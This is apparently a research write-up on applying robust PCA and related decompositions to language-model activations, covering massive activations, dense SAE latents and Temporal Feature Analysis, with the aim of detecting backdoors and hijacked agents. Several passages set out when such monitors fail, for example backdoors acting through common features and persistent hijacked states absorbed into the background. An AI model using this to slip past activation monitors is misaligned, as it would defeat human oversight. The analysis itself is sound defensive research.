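None of this work measures ‖v‖₁ for rare features, which we'd need to predict PCP's behaviour. Even partial alignment with a coordinate could help, though. Suppose that one coordinate holds half of v's squared length and the rest is spread like a random direction. If the feature fires on 1,000 tokens, L takes all of the spread part, but S keeps about 0.64a in that coordinate at each of those tokens. PCP would find the right tokens but show only one coordinate of the feature.

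### Adding a background

Real tokens also contain a background. Suppose every token contains a fixed amount b of another unit vector w, whose coordinates are all ±1/√d, and that v is random but perpendicular to w. We want PCP to put bw in L and av in S.

Because the anomaly fills whole rows, the data don't determine how much of w belongs to it. PCP sets the amount by minimizing the nuclear norm of L plus λ‖S‖₁. Moving an amount h of w from S to L at one affected token adds about h/√N to the nuclear norm and reduces λ‖S‖₁ by h/√N times sgn(s)·w, where s is that token's row of S. These changes cancel when sgn(s)·w = 1. For a random v, sgn(s)·w usually starts between about −0.6 and 0.6, and a small shift along w brings it to 1.

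The error in the background at the affected tokens is typically about 3% of a, provided that the background is strong compared with this shift. The limit for keeping the rest of the anomaly out of L is still about 43 tokens. For a well-spread background of rank 16, the same calculation gives an error of about 12% of a. Exact recovery is no longer guaranteed, but PCP can still find an anomaly in a new direction if it is rare enough, and describe it fairly well.

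The outcome is quite different if the background already uses v. Suppose that every token has the feature at strength b, and that k tokens have an extra amount a. Since v already has a large singular value, a small extra amount adds only about a/√N per token to the nuclear norm, compared with 38a/√N in S. Both costs are proportional to k, so making the anomaly rarer doesn't help. The certificate with S = 0 works at any firing rate if

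(1 + a/b) · max|v_j| ≤ 1

For a random direction, this allows a to reach about 12b. Even if a common feature is 13 times its usual strength on a single token, PCP puts all of it in the background and leaves S empty. PCP could therefore miss a backdoor that strongly activates a common feature, but it would detect one that adds a new direction to the same few tokens.

### Why changing λ doesn't solve the problem

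With no background, the two conditions for an arbitrary weight are:

- everything goes into S if k ≤ 1/(λ²s), where s is the number of nonzero coordinates of v
- everything goes into L if k ≥ max v_j²/λ²

Doubling λ therefore divides both thresholds by four. Suppose a feature counts as rare if it fires on fewer than 1,000 of the 100,000 tokens. To set the threshold at 1,000 tokens, λ must be about 0.00066 for a flat direction and about 0.032, or 48 times larger, for a direction along one coordinate.

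| λ | Flat direction: switches to L at | Random direction: begins to enter L above | Random direction: wholly in L from | One coordinate: switches to L at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00066 | 1,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | about 13,000 tokens | never |
| 0.0032 (standard) | 43 tokens | 43 tokens | about 570 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| 0.032 | always in L | any number of tokens | about 6 tokens | 1,000 tokens |

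The smallest λ in the table would put a one-coordinate feature in S even if it were active on every token, while the largest would put a flat anomaly in the background even if it occurred only once. The thresholds for flat and one-coordinate directions always differ by a factor of d, so no λ sets the same cutoff for "rare" in both cases.

Raising λ when S is very sparse, as Candès and colleagues suggest, is wrong for a feature spread across many dimensions. A feature with a random direction that is active on 100 tokens fills only 0.1% of the matrix, but λ would have to fall to about 0.0021 to keep the feature entirely in S.

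Solving the program for many values of λ, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues propose, would show the values at which each feature moves from S to L. This 100-token feature starts to move at λ = 0.0021 and finishes at about 0.0075. A feature along one coordinate would also switch at 0.0075 if it fired on about 18,000 tokens. The λ at which a feature moves depends on both its firing rate and its spread over the coordinates, so we can't infer the firing rate from it unless we already know the spread.

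## Massive activations: structure that is both low-rank and sparse

Most large language models contain something close to a feature direction that lies along one coordinate. In their middle layers, a few fixed coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, nearly always including the first token of the sequence. Taken alone, these massive activations form a matrix of rank about 1 with very few nonzero entries, so they fit the descriptions of a background and an anomaly equally well.

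### Size, position and life cycle

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations are 1,000 to 10,000 times the typical magnitude. They occur mainly in coordinates 447, 378 and 138 in GPT-2, 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same three Llama coordinates in Llama 3 8B. They also trained their own 7-billion-parameter model, whose largest activation was 3,818. When they trained it without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation was 12,275 and the model predicted text slightly worse.

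One or two early blocks add the massive activations to the residual stream, the middle layers barely change them, and a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for four models, with their block numbers converted to layers. The last column is the share of the vocabulary that produces massive activations when placed first in a sequence.

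| Model | Layers | Values appear in layer | Values cancelled in layer | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 | 99.65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 99.93% |

The same words rarely have this effect later in a sequence, so position matters far more than meaning. The main exceptions are delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also places the onset in Qwen3 8B at layer 7, and reports a single onset layer in each of the other models examined.

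The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed proportions. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input. This similarity is weak evidence that the ordinary coordinates match, because a few huge values dominate any comparison of directions. According to Sun and colleagues, the ordinary coordinates can still differ substantially.

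Suppose that a 1,000-token sequence in a model with 4,096 coordinates has three entries of 3,000 at its first token and values of about 1 everywhere else. Those three entries contribute 87% of the sum of squares. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that a first token whose activation vector has a much larger norm than the others creates a dominant singular value. This explains the dominant first component in Delisle and Tan's models.

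### How a feed-forward block produces them

In Llama-style models, the feed-forward block (the MLP of the first section) computes

y = W_down (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

Here h is the token's normalised vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero.

Sun and colleagues observed that in Llama 2 7B, SiLU acts almost like the identity on tokens with massive activations. If we replace SiLU(x) with x, every output coordinate becomes a quadratic function of h. For the coordinates with massive activations, one term dominates this function, and it involves nearly the same direction s each time:

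y_j ≈ c_j (s·h)²

A token whose vector aligns with s therefore gets large outputs in all these coordinates, in the fixed proportions c_j. The first token reliably aligns with s because it can attend only to itself, which reduces attention to a fixed linear map. Delimiters attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the assumption that SiLU acts like the identity. They compared its input and output at the first token in six models. Under that assumption, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1.

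| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

They conclude that the assumption approximately holds only in LLaMA-2-7B, the model the earlier paper analyzed in detail. That paper had said that other models share the general mechanism but differ in the details.

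In the alternative account, a single coordinate of h controls the effect (coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B). In one example, its value at the first token was 8.8, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors and found that moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations of up to about 400, while moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 produced none. They also prove that when one input coordinate x is very large, the output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that vector is almost exactly one column of W_down. In the other five models, it combines two or three columns of similar shape.

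The disagreement matters little for PCP because in both accounts the block's output at token i is a token-dependent number times a fixed vector, and a matrix with such rows has rank 1. The gated design isn't essential to massive activations, since Sun and colleagues still got values of 637 when they replaced every feed-forward block with more attention.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention from other tokens regardless of its meaning. Massive activations help create sinks through the normalisation step before attention, which divides each vector by its length. At a token with massive activations, the huge coordinates determine the length, so the division shrinks the other coordinates to almost zero. The result is nearly the same sparse vector every time, so the key computed from it is also nearly the same. An attention head can learn queries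 that match this key, which gives it a default place to put attention that isn't useful elsewhere.

An intervention on LLaMA-3.2-1B supports this account. The first token normally receives 89% of the attention in the layer after the massive activations appear. When Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 with −7.5 or less, the massive activations disappeared and the first token's share fell to 46%.

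However, training experiments show that attention sinks can form without massive activations. Adding a second normalisation after each block reduced the largest value in Sun and colleagues' model from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports the same outcome from weakening gradients along the value path. Gates on the attention output have had mixed effects. In Sun and colleagues' model, a gate that depends on the current activation reduced the largest value to 202 and the share of heads with a sink to 4.5%. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that massive activations and sinks also both fell in Pythia-410M. In the small models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a gate reduced the largest value from 74.9 to 36.2 but lowered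 attention to the sink by only 17%, which is within the variation between training runs. The presence of massive activations in an activation matrix therefore can't be inferred from attention patterns alone.

### Models with hybrid linear attention

Many newer models use full attention in only some layers. The other layers use linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state and so needs less computation on long texts. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each full-attention layer. In one example they traced, the next layer cancels most of the peak.

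Massive activations shrink less between peaks when full-attention layers are more frequent. In one family of 1.3-billion-parameter models, the linear layers between two peaks retained on average 18% of the smaller peak when one layer in 12 used full attention, 27% when one in six did, and 78% when one in three did. The same pattern of peaks and plateaus appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear.

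In a conventional transformer, activation matrices from nearly all middle layers have the same dominant pattern. In a hybrid model where only a few layers use full attention, neighbouring layers can have very different matrices, so whether the problem arises may depend on which layer a researcher records.

### Two acceptable splits

Suppose M contains the activations for 100 sequences of 1,000 tokens from Llama 3 8B, so N = 100,000 and d = 4,096. Suppose also that each first token has the same large value in the three known coordinates, that no other token has massive activations, and that the rest of M is a well-spread background of rank 16. The massive activations then fill 300 of the 410 million entries and have rank 1.

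If we assign the massive activations to S, the background has rank 16 and there are 300 errors, whereas assigning them to L gives a background of rank 17 and no errors. Both splits are low-rank plus sparse by any reasonable standard. A single nonzero entry is ambiguous in the same way, but massive activations can account for most of the variance in M.

Zhou and colleagues explain that Theorem 1.1 assumes random positions to rule out a sparse part that is also low-rank. Massive activations form such a part because they always appear at the same coordinates. Xu and colleagues similarly require the background to be spread over many tokens, because a low-rank matrix with only a few nonzero rows can't be distinguished from a few outlying tokens.

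### The incoherence calculation

Now suppose that the massive activations belong to the background. In the simplest case, one of the background's directions lies exactly along coordinate j. Row j of V then has squared length 1. Incoherence requires this to be at most μr/d, so

μ ≥ d/r

The theorem of Candès and colleagues requires r ≤ ρ_r · d/(μ(log N)²). Substituting the smallest possible μ gives

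r ≤ ρ_r · r/(log N)²

The rank cancels, leaving (log N)² ≤ ρ_r. For 100,000 tokens, this requires ρ_r to be at least 132. The constant can't be that large, because the theorem would then also guarantee recovery when the background is perfectly spread and has rank d. No error can be recovered in that case, since the background's tangent space contains every N-by-d matrix. The condition therefore fails at every rank, and collecting more tokens makes it harder to meet because (log N)² grows.

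Spreading the direction over three equal coordinates divides the requirement by three, but even if ρ_r were 1, the direction would need at least 133 such coordinates.

The token side fails separately. If a background pattern occurs equally on k tokens and nowhere else, some row of U has squared length at least 1/k, so μ ≥ N/(kr). The rank condition then requires

k/N ≥ (log N)²/(ρ_r · d)

With ρ_r = 1, at least 3.2% of tokens would have to share the pattern. First tokens reach that rate only in sequences of 31 tokens or fewer. For the example with 100 first tokens, the three incoherence conditions give:

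| Condition | μ is at least | ρ_r would have to be at least |
|---|---|---|
| Spread over coordinates | 1,365/r | 44 |
| Spread over tokens | 1,000/r | 32 |
| Product UVᵀ, if this pattern is the whole background | 1.4 million | 44,000 |

If only one token in the matrix had massive activations, the token condition alone would require ρ_r to be above 3,200.

Much milder outliers also violate the coordinate condition. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured how variance is spread across coordinates in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance (1% to 17% across models), and the top five together held about 19% (4% to 31%).

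These shares are far below those Delisle and Tan found for the first principal component, probably because the two studies used different layers. Chakraborty and colleagues use the last layer by default, where the model has already cancelled most massive activations. In the middle layers of all eight models, they also found that nearly all the variance lies in one direction.

A variance share gives a lower bound on μ. If a coordinate holds a share q of a low-rank matrix's total squared size, its row of V has squared length at least q, because q is a weighted average of the row's squared entries and the squared length is their sum. If one coordinate holds 9% of the background's total squared size, μ is at least 0.09d/r, and ρ_r would have to be at least 12. Even a 1% share would require ρ_r to be at least 1.3.

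### Background or anomaly?

If the massive activations belong to S instead, they add three errors to each affected token and 100 to each affected coordinate. The worst-case condition of Hsu and colleagues allows up to 17 errors per token and 416 per coordinate when the background is perfectly flat and has rank 16. In this idealised example, PCP with a suitable λ is therefore guaranteed to return the split with the massive activations in S.

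The standard weight also favours putting the pattern in S, because a pattern on so few coordinates adds little to the objective there. If the massive vector has length a, the pattern would add 0.55a to the objective in S, compared with 10a in L if we ignore its small overlap with the rest of the background. Putting it in L gives a lower objective only when λ is more than 18 times the standard value.

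Whether massive activations belong in S depends on whether we compare sequences or tokens. They occur in every sequence, so they are background across sequences, but they are rare across tokens because they occur on only one in 1,000. PCP uses only the rows in its input matrix, so the result depends on which tokens we collect. If we instead collected the first tokens of 100,000 sequences, every row would contain the pattern, and PCP at the standard weight would put it in L. The pattern would usually be absent if we collected only the last token of each prompt.

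If massive activations end up in S, its largest entries will mark first tokens and delimiters, which are among the most predictable tokens in the data. A researcher can still use S to detect anomalies, but would have to set these entries aside first.

Discarding S as noise would be a mistake, though. When Su and colleagues deleted the first token's four largest coordinates before every full-attention layer in six hybrid models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. In two of the models, they also tried deleting four random coordinates instead, and performance stayed close to normal.

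### What the usual remedies do to the guarantee

**Dropping the first token** removes rows from both L and S, so it can't raise the rank of L or add errors to S. If this removes every massive activation, it fixes both sides of the incoherence condition, but we miss any anomalies at those positions. If some massive activations remain, the token side gets worse. Suppose one delimiter in our example also had massive activations. After we drop the 100 first tokens, the pattern occurs on one token instead of 101, so the lower bound on μ rises about a hundredfold. Massive activations left on delimiters might explain why dropping the first position helped Llama 3.1 8B but not Qwen 2.5 7B in Delisle and Tan's tests. It is safer to drop every token whose vector has an extremely large norm, wherever it occurs.

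Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the five highest-variance coordinates at three standard deviations from the mean, and the ranking of their eight models by effective rank stayed the same. That is reassuring for their comparison, but clipping doesn't help PCP's guarantee, which already allows errors of any size. Clipping leaves a smaller pattern on the same tokens and coordinates, so the lower bound on μ stays the same. Ordinary PCA does benefit from the smaller values, though they can still be large. If one token in 1,000 has a value of 3,000 and the rest are around 1, the standard deviation is about 95, so clipping leaves a value of nearly 290.

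Dividing each column by its standard deviation preserves the rank of L and the support of S, so M is still the sum of a low-rank and a sparse matrix. But a direction along one coordinate stays along that coordinate, so μ is still at least d/r. If the direction has three unequal nonzero coordinates, rescaling can at best make them equal, which lowers the bound to d/(3r). Rescaling also changes what PCP returns, because an error in a shrunken column now adds less to the objective.

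Dividing each token's row by its length, as the network's own normalisation does, also preserves rank and support. The pattern still occurs on the same few tokens, so the token condition still fails. The division also hides other anomalies at those tokens. With three entries of 3,000, the first token's vector is about 80 times as long as an ordinary one, so the other entries in that row shrink about 80 times more than they would in an ordinary row.

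**Deleting coordinates.** Removing the three columns discards only 0.07% of the matrix, and it repairs both the low-rank and sparse parts if the massive activations are confined to those columns. We would then miss any anomaly along those coordinates. Three may also be too few, given the dozens of outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues found.

A random rotation spreads the massive activations over all 4,096 coordinates, which largely removes the coordinate problem but not the token problem. The pattern is no longer sparse, and by the calculation in the previous section, PCP at the standard weight would put about 95% of it in L. The 100 tokens that were the most prominent anomalies before the rotation would then be mostly background.

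## Dense features in Gemma 2 2B

Massive activations appear at only a few tokens. Other signals are active on a large share of the text, and they determine much of what PCP would put in the background. Researchers noticed these signals through SAEs, where some latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, often for no obvious reason. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun and colleagues argue that these latents reflect something in the language model itself, though many people had assumed they were noise. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, whose width of 2,304 we used for the single rare feature.

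### Removing the dense directions

Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25, the model's last, and identified its dense latents. They removed the part of every activation that lies in the span of those latents' directions, then trained a new SAE on the remainder. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of latents that weren't dense.

Almost no new dense latents appeared, while the comparison SAE still had many. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have replaced the old ones. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levels off within roughly the first 100,000 steps, so longer training doesn't get rid of them.

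The experiment traces dense latents to the activations, but it doesn't show that each dense latent means something. The two sets contained the same number of latents but probably accounted for different amounts of variance, since latents that fire frequently tend to account for more. A comparison that removed equal variance would be more convincing.

Most dense latents also have a partner that points in nearly the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues score latent i by the largest value, over all other latents j, of

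cos(encoder i, encoder j) × cos(decoder i, decoder j)

The score is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Near-duplicates would also score high, but the SAEs contained none. Most dense latents score above 0.9, especially those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to represent both directions along a line. Such a pair therefore represents one quantity that can be positive or negative, and adds only one to the rank of the background.

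### What the dense latents track

To identify these quantities, Sun and colleagues ran automatic tests on Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer of the model.

| Type | Signal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation above 0.4 in absolute value |
| Context-binding | Current topic of the passage | Over 75% of steering changes go the intended way |
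| Nullspace | For some, how uncertain the next prediction is | Over 0.2 of the encoder's length in the ten output directions with least effect |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Detection score above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Leading direction of variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

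Position matters for every prediction, so a dense feature could plausibly represent it. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs are prominent before layer 10, while latents that track position in the whole text occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they seem to track real paragraph boundaries. The meaningful-word latents are in the early layers. For many of them, predicting whether the latent fires from the token's part of speech scores about 0.8, where chance is 0.5.

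The alphabet latents are dense only at the end of the model. Layer 25 has 114 of them, and the 21 that are dense make up 20% of that layer's dense latents. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 99 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with T. A narrower one, for words that begin with "br", fires on 0.6% of tokens.

Nullspace latents point along directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts next. They make up only 0.4% of the latents at layer 25 but 40% of its dense latents, and three quarters of them are dense. When Sun and colleagues erased the information along one pair of nullspace latents, the model's predictions became more certain. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the scale factor of the normalisation step. This suggests that a large value along this direction makes normalisation shrink the vector's other components, as a massive activation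 does. Erasing other nullspace latents made almost no difference, so the explanation doesn't cover the whole group.

One pair of latents reproduces most of the first principal component. The other dense latents lie mostly outside the span of even the top five components. A background made up of a few principal components would therefore leave out most of the dense features.

Fewer than half of the dense latents fit these categories. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Dense latents are also active together so often that an SAE can reconstruct the activations equally well from mixtures of the true directions. This would make individual latents hard to interpret even if the subspace is meaningful.

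### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

The context-binding latents are the most relevant to anomaly detection. They occur in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. In one passage, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino while its paired latent fired on the search for a buyer. In another, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested whether these directions influence what the model writes. They gave the model at least 400 tokens of text and let it continue, first normally and then while pushing its activations towards one latent or the other. To do this, they removed the pair's existing values and added the chosen latent at twice its earlier strength in that text. Another language model judged whether each continuation resembled passages where the first latent had fired, passages where the second had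 fired, or neither clearly.

When steering changed the verdict, it usually did so in the intended direction. This happened in 81.5% of changed verdicts for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12, whereas about half would be expected if steering had no effect. For the 11 highest-scoring pairs, only 2–5% of the verdicts were unclear, but this rose to 53–80% when the judge compared the continuations with passages from other texts. So the latents seem to store whichever topic is current. Sun and colleagues concede that the latents could instead represent some general property that people find hard to name.

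### Where PCP would put dense features

A feature with a random direction goes entirely into L once it fires on about 0.57% of tokens, and dense latents fire at least 17 times as often. That threshold assumes equal strength at every active token, but dense latents can vary in strength and still go entirely into L. Taken alone, a latent that fires on 10% of tokens does so if its peak is at most about four times its root-mean-square strength when active. For a latent that fires on half of all tokens, the limit is about nine times its root-mean-square strength. A latent whose direction lies along a single coordinate would be an exception, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many coordinates the dense directions occupy.

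The background L therefore varies across tokens with the position in the sentence, the topic of the passage and the model's confidence. A researcher who discards L to study S also loses these signals.

Dense features also use up the permitted rank. If 21 latents are 20% of the dense latents in layer 25, that layer has about 105. Even if they all came in opposite pairs, they could span about 50 independent directions. For 100,000 tokens, the theorem for random errors covers rank 17 at most, even with the most favourable constants. The worst-case condition of Hsu and colleagues still applies at rank 50 if the background is perfectly flat, but it allows only three errors per token. Most earlier layers have fewer dense latents, so the shortfall may be smaller there.

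PCP can miss a backdoor that acts through a common feature. Context-binding latents make this more likely because the model can represent a rare topic along a common direction. For example, it might represent a backdoor's unusual trigger subject with a latent that it also uses for casinos and healthcare.

PCP also misses abnormal behaviour that is frequent in the data, like the motionless person in the airport video. Suppose an attacker hijacks an AI agent halfway through a task, and we record only that task. A feature that marks the hijacked state fires on half of the tokens. If the feature's direction is spread out, PCP puts it in the background, and the hijacking doesn't appear in S.

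A behaviour that looks rare to a person can still be too common for PCP. If a feature is active throughout one of 100 documents, each 1,000 tokens long, it fires on 1% of tokens, which is enough for L to absorb a random direction completely. To stay entirely in S, the feature would have to occur in no more than one document in 2,304. Adding ordinary text to the matrix can make the feature rare enough, provided the behaviour doesn't occur in the added text.

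The mix of languages in the sample matters in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) looks for language features among latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens in a given language. In a mostly English sample, a latent for another language could fire rarely enough for PCP to treat it as an anomaly.

### Are dense latents training artefacts?

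In a 2025 Google DeepMind post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute dense latents to the way SAEs enforce sparsity. The usual penalty counts the active latents on each token, so it depends only on the average firing rate across latents. Ten latents that each fire on 5% of tokens incur the same penalty as one that fires on 41% and nine that each fire on 1%. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage a few very frequent latents if they help reconstruct the activations.

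Smith and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate, and trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the larger Gemma 2 9B. The dense latents largely disappeared, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. Interpretability scores weighted by firing rate also tended to improve. An SAE therefore doesn't need dense latents to reconstruct activations well, but the signal they carried may still be real. Smith and colleagues note that the penalty may merely split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret.

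An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different individual latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reproduces this pattern in synthetic data with known features. Features that shared a low-rank block were much less stable as individual directions than other features, but the subspace they spanned was reproducible, so an unstable latent can come from a real subspace.

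Dense latents also persist in large dictionaries, where one might expect each to have split into many rare ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features in a dictionary of 30 million and found plausible interpretations for six, mostly to do with syntax or tokenisation. They didn't form opposite pairs, but the dictionary came from a transcoder, which predicts what the network's MLPs compute instead of rebuilding activations. The pairs may therefore be specific to how SAEs represent a line.

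Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) also found evidence in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* that some signals last for many tokens. After a latent fired, activations along its direction stayed elevated for longer in natural documents than in sequences of sentences from unrelated documents. Past latents helped reconstruct later activations, but only when they came from the true preceding text. The study didn't single out dense latents, but this kind of persistence would make a feature fire often within a document.

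On balance, the evidence favours a real dense subspace, though the individual latents are less reliable. The dispute matters less for PCP than for SAEs, because changing an SAE's penalty doesn't change the activation matrix. If a subspace is strongly active on many tokens, PCP will mostly put that activity in L, whether the subspace holds a few dense features or many sparse ones. Unstable individual latents aren't a problem for PCP either, since L only has to capture the subspace.

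### Background as what the context predicts

PCP ignores the order of the tokens. Shuffling the rows of M only shuffles the rows of L and S in the same way. But text is ordered, and much of a token's activation carries over from earlier tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define the background differently. Its method, Temporal Feature Analysis, separates what can be predicted from the context from what is new at the current token.

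They first measured how much of a token's activation can be predicted from its context. Projecting the activation onto the span of the previous 500 activations captured up to 80% of the variance. A random 500-dimensional subspace of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would capture about 22% on average, so the context carries a lot of information about the current token. The number of directions in use also grew with position in the text. Ordinary SAEs don't account for either fact, because they encode each token separately and use the same sparsity rule at every position.

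Temporal Feature Analysis writes the activation at token t as

x_t = D z_p + D z_n + error

D is a dictionary of directions, z_p is the predictable code and z_n is the new, or "novel", code. The method computes them in three steps:

1. Multiply each token's activation by Dᵀ and set negative values to zero.
2. Apply an attention layer in which the current token supplies the query and the earlier tokens supply everything else. The output is z_p.
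3. Subtract D z_p from x_t and encode the remainder as an ordinary SAE would, keeping only the largest values. The result is z_n.

Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention layer to minimise

average over t of ‖x_t − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + γR(z_n)

where R is a sparsity penalty and γ is its weight. Only z_n has to be sparse. The current token helps to choose which parts of the past the method uses, so z_p isn't a forecast in the strict sense. It is the part of the current activation that the attention layer can assemble from earlier ones.

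### What Temporal Feature Analysis found

Lubana and colleagues trained the method on a billion tokens of activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table compares how much variance the method and a standard SAE explain. The last column gives the predictable part's share of the reconstructed vector's length.

| Text | Standard SAE | Both parts together | Predictable part alone | New part alone | Predictable share of length |
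|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 72% | 73% | 11% | 64% | 76% |
| Web | 79% | 79% | 17% | 66% | 81% |
| Code | 75% | 75% | 14% | 65% | 74% |

The predictable part has most of the length but explains little of the variance, so much of it must change slowly or not at all. A separate test supports this. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into slow and fast components and compared each code with both, on a scale where 1 means that the two have the same similarity structure. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow component and 0.18 for the fast one, while the new code scored 0.19 for the slow component and 0.75 for the fast one. Standard SAEs scored about 0.36 for slow and 0.54 for fast, so they mainly reflect what changes quickly.

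The predictable code also had low rank, although the objective does not require it. It used about 2,000 dictionary directions, but its effective rank within sequences was only 20–30, compared with about 400 for the new code. PCP searches for a few patterns that all texts share, whereas here each text can have its own few patterns, so the total over many texts could be much larger. Lubana and colleagues mention that a penalty like the nuclear norm could enforce low rank, but note that the necessary SVDs would take a lot of computation.

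In 50 synthetic stories with marked events, the predictable codes of two tokens were much more similar when the tokens belonged to the same event. The new codes and standard SAEs showed little of this structure. In 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable code separated the user's words from the assistant's, even though the training data came from a model without chat training.

The most direct causal test used a 3-by-3 grid with a random word at each position. The model processed a 500-token random walk on the grid and learned which words were neighbours. The predictable codes reproduced the grid's layout. Lubana and colleagues then replaced the final token's representation with that of another grid position, to test whether the model would predict the new position's neighbours. This worked for four of the nine positions. Two of these four also responded to a change in the new code, as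 reported in an appendix, so the separation isn't perfect.

Luo and colleagues obtained worse results from the same method. With equal training data and 16,384 latents, it explained 62% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B, while a standard SAE explained 73%. The new code's latents were also less interpretable, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.87. The attention layer added over a billion parameters to an SAE of 75 million. Lubana and colleagues describe their design as a first example that they hadn't tuned much, which may explain part of the difference.

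Other designs also separate slow from fast features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves a fixed group of latents for high-level features and trains them to stay similar from token to token. The SAE of Luo and colleagues learns how quickly each latent's past activity fades. It adds only 16,384 parameters and explained as much variance in Gemma as the standard SAE.

### No guarantee of a unique split

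Temporal Feature Analysis has no counterpart to PCP's recovery theorems. The propositions in *Priors in Time* describe what ordinary SAEs assume about time, but they don't give conditions under which the predictable and new parts are unique.

The objective can have several solutions. Both codes use the same dictionary, and the error depends only on their sum. The version that keeps a fixed number of new latents has no separate penalty, so two pairs of codes with the same sum have the same loss. Which pair the model learns then depends on the limits of the attention layer and the course of training.

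This freedom causes trouble during training. The two codes compete, and in some runs the new code suddenly became dominant and left the predictable code useless. This was rare for Gemma but frequent for Llama until Lubana and colleagues let the number of new latents vary between tokens. In a deeper layer of Llama, the new code often became dominant. Lubana and colleagues think this reflects a real difference between layers, but without a uniqueness result, such a difference is hard to distinguish from a training failure.

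Defining background by predictability changes which anomalies get absorbed into it. When an attacker hijacks the agent halfway through a task, the context doesn't predict the malicious instruction, so the instruction should appear in the new code even if its effects then last for half the recording. But once the hijacked state has persisted for a while, the attention layer can rebuild it from earlier tokens, and it becomes background. Luo and colleagues tested a related case, in which a monitor read records of an agent's actions that contained injected instructions. The slowest 1% of their latents still carried a signal of the injection hundreds of tokens later. A monitor that looked only at what was new could miss that signal.

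## Whole tokens that do not fit the background

When an anomaly fills a token's whole row, the background in that row can't be recovered, but it may still be possible to identify the anomalous tokens. Xu and colleagues designed a convex program, called Outlier Pursuit, to do this. It assumes that each token is either clean, with a row in the background's r-dimensional subspace, or an outlier, whose row can be anything. Vaswani and colleagues consider this a better model than scattered errors when the cause is malicious, as when someone answers every survey question falsely.

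### Penalising rows instead of entries

With tokens as rows, Outlier Pursuit solves

minimise ‖L‖\* + λ(‖s₁‖ + … + ‖s_N‖) subject to L + S = M

where ‖sᵢ‖ is the Euclidean length of row i of S. The solver shortens each row of S by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it is shorter than that. A row therefore tends to be zero as a whole, whereas in PCP individual entries do.

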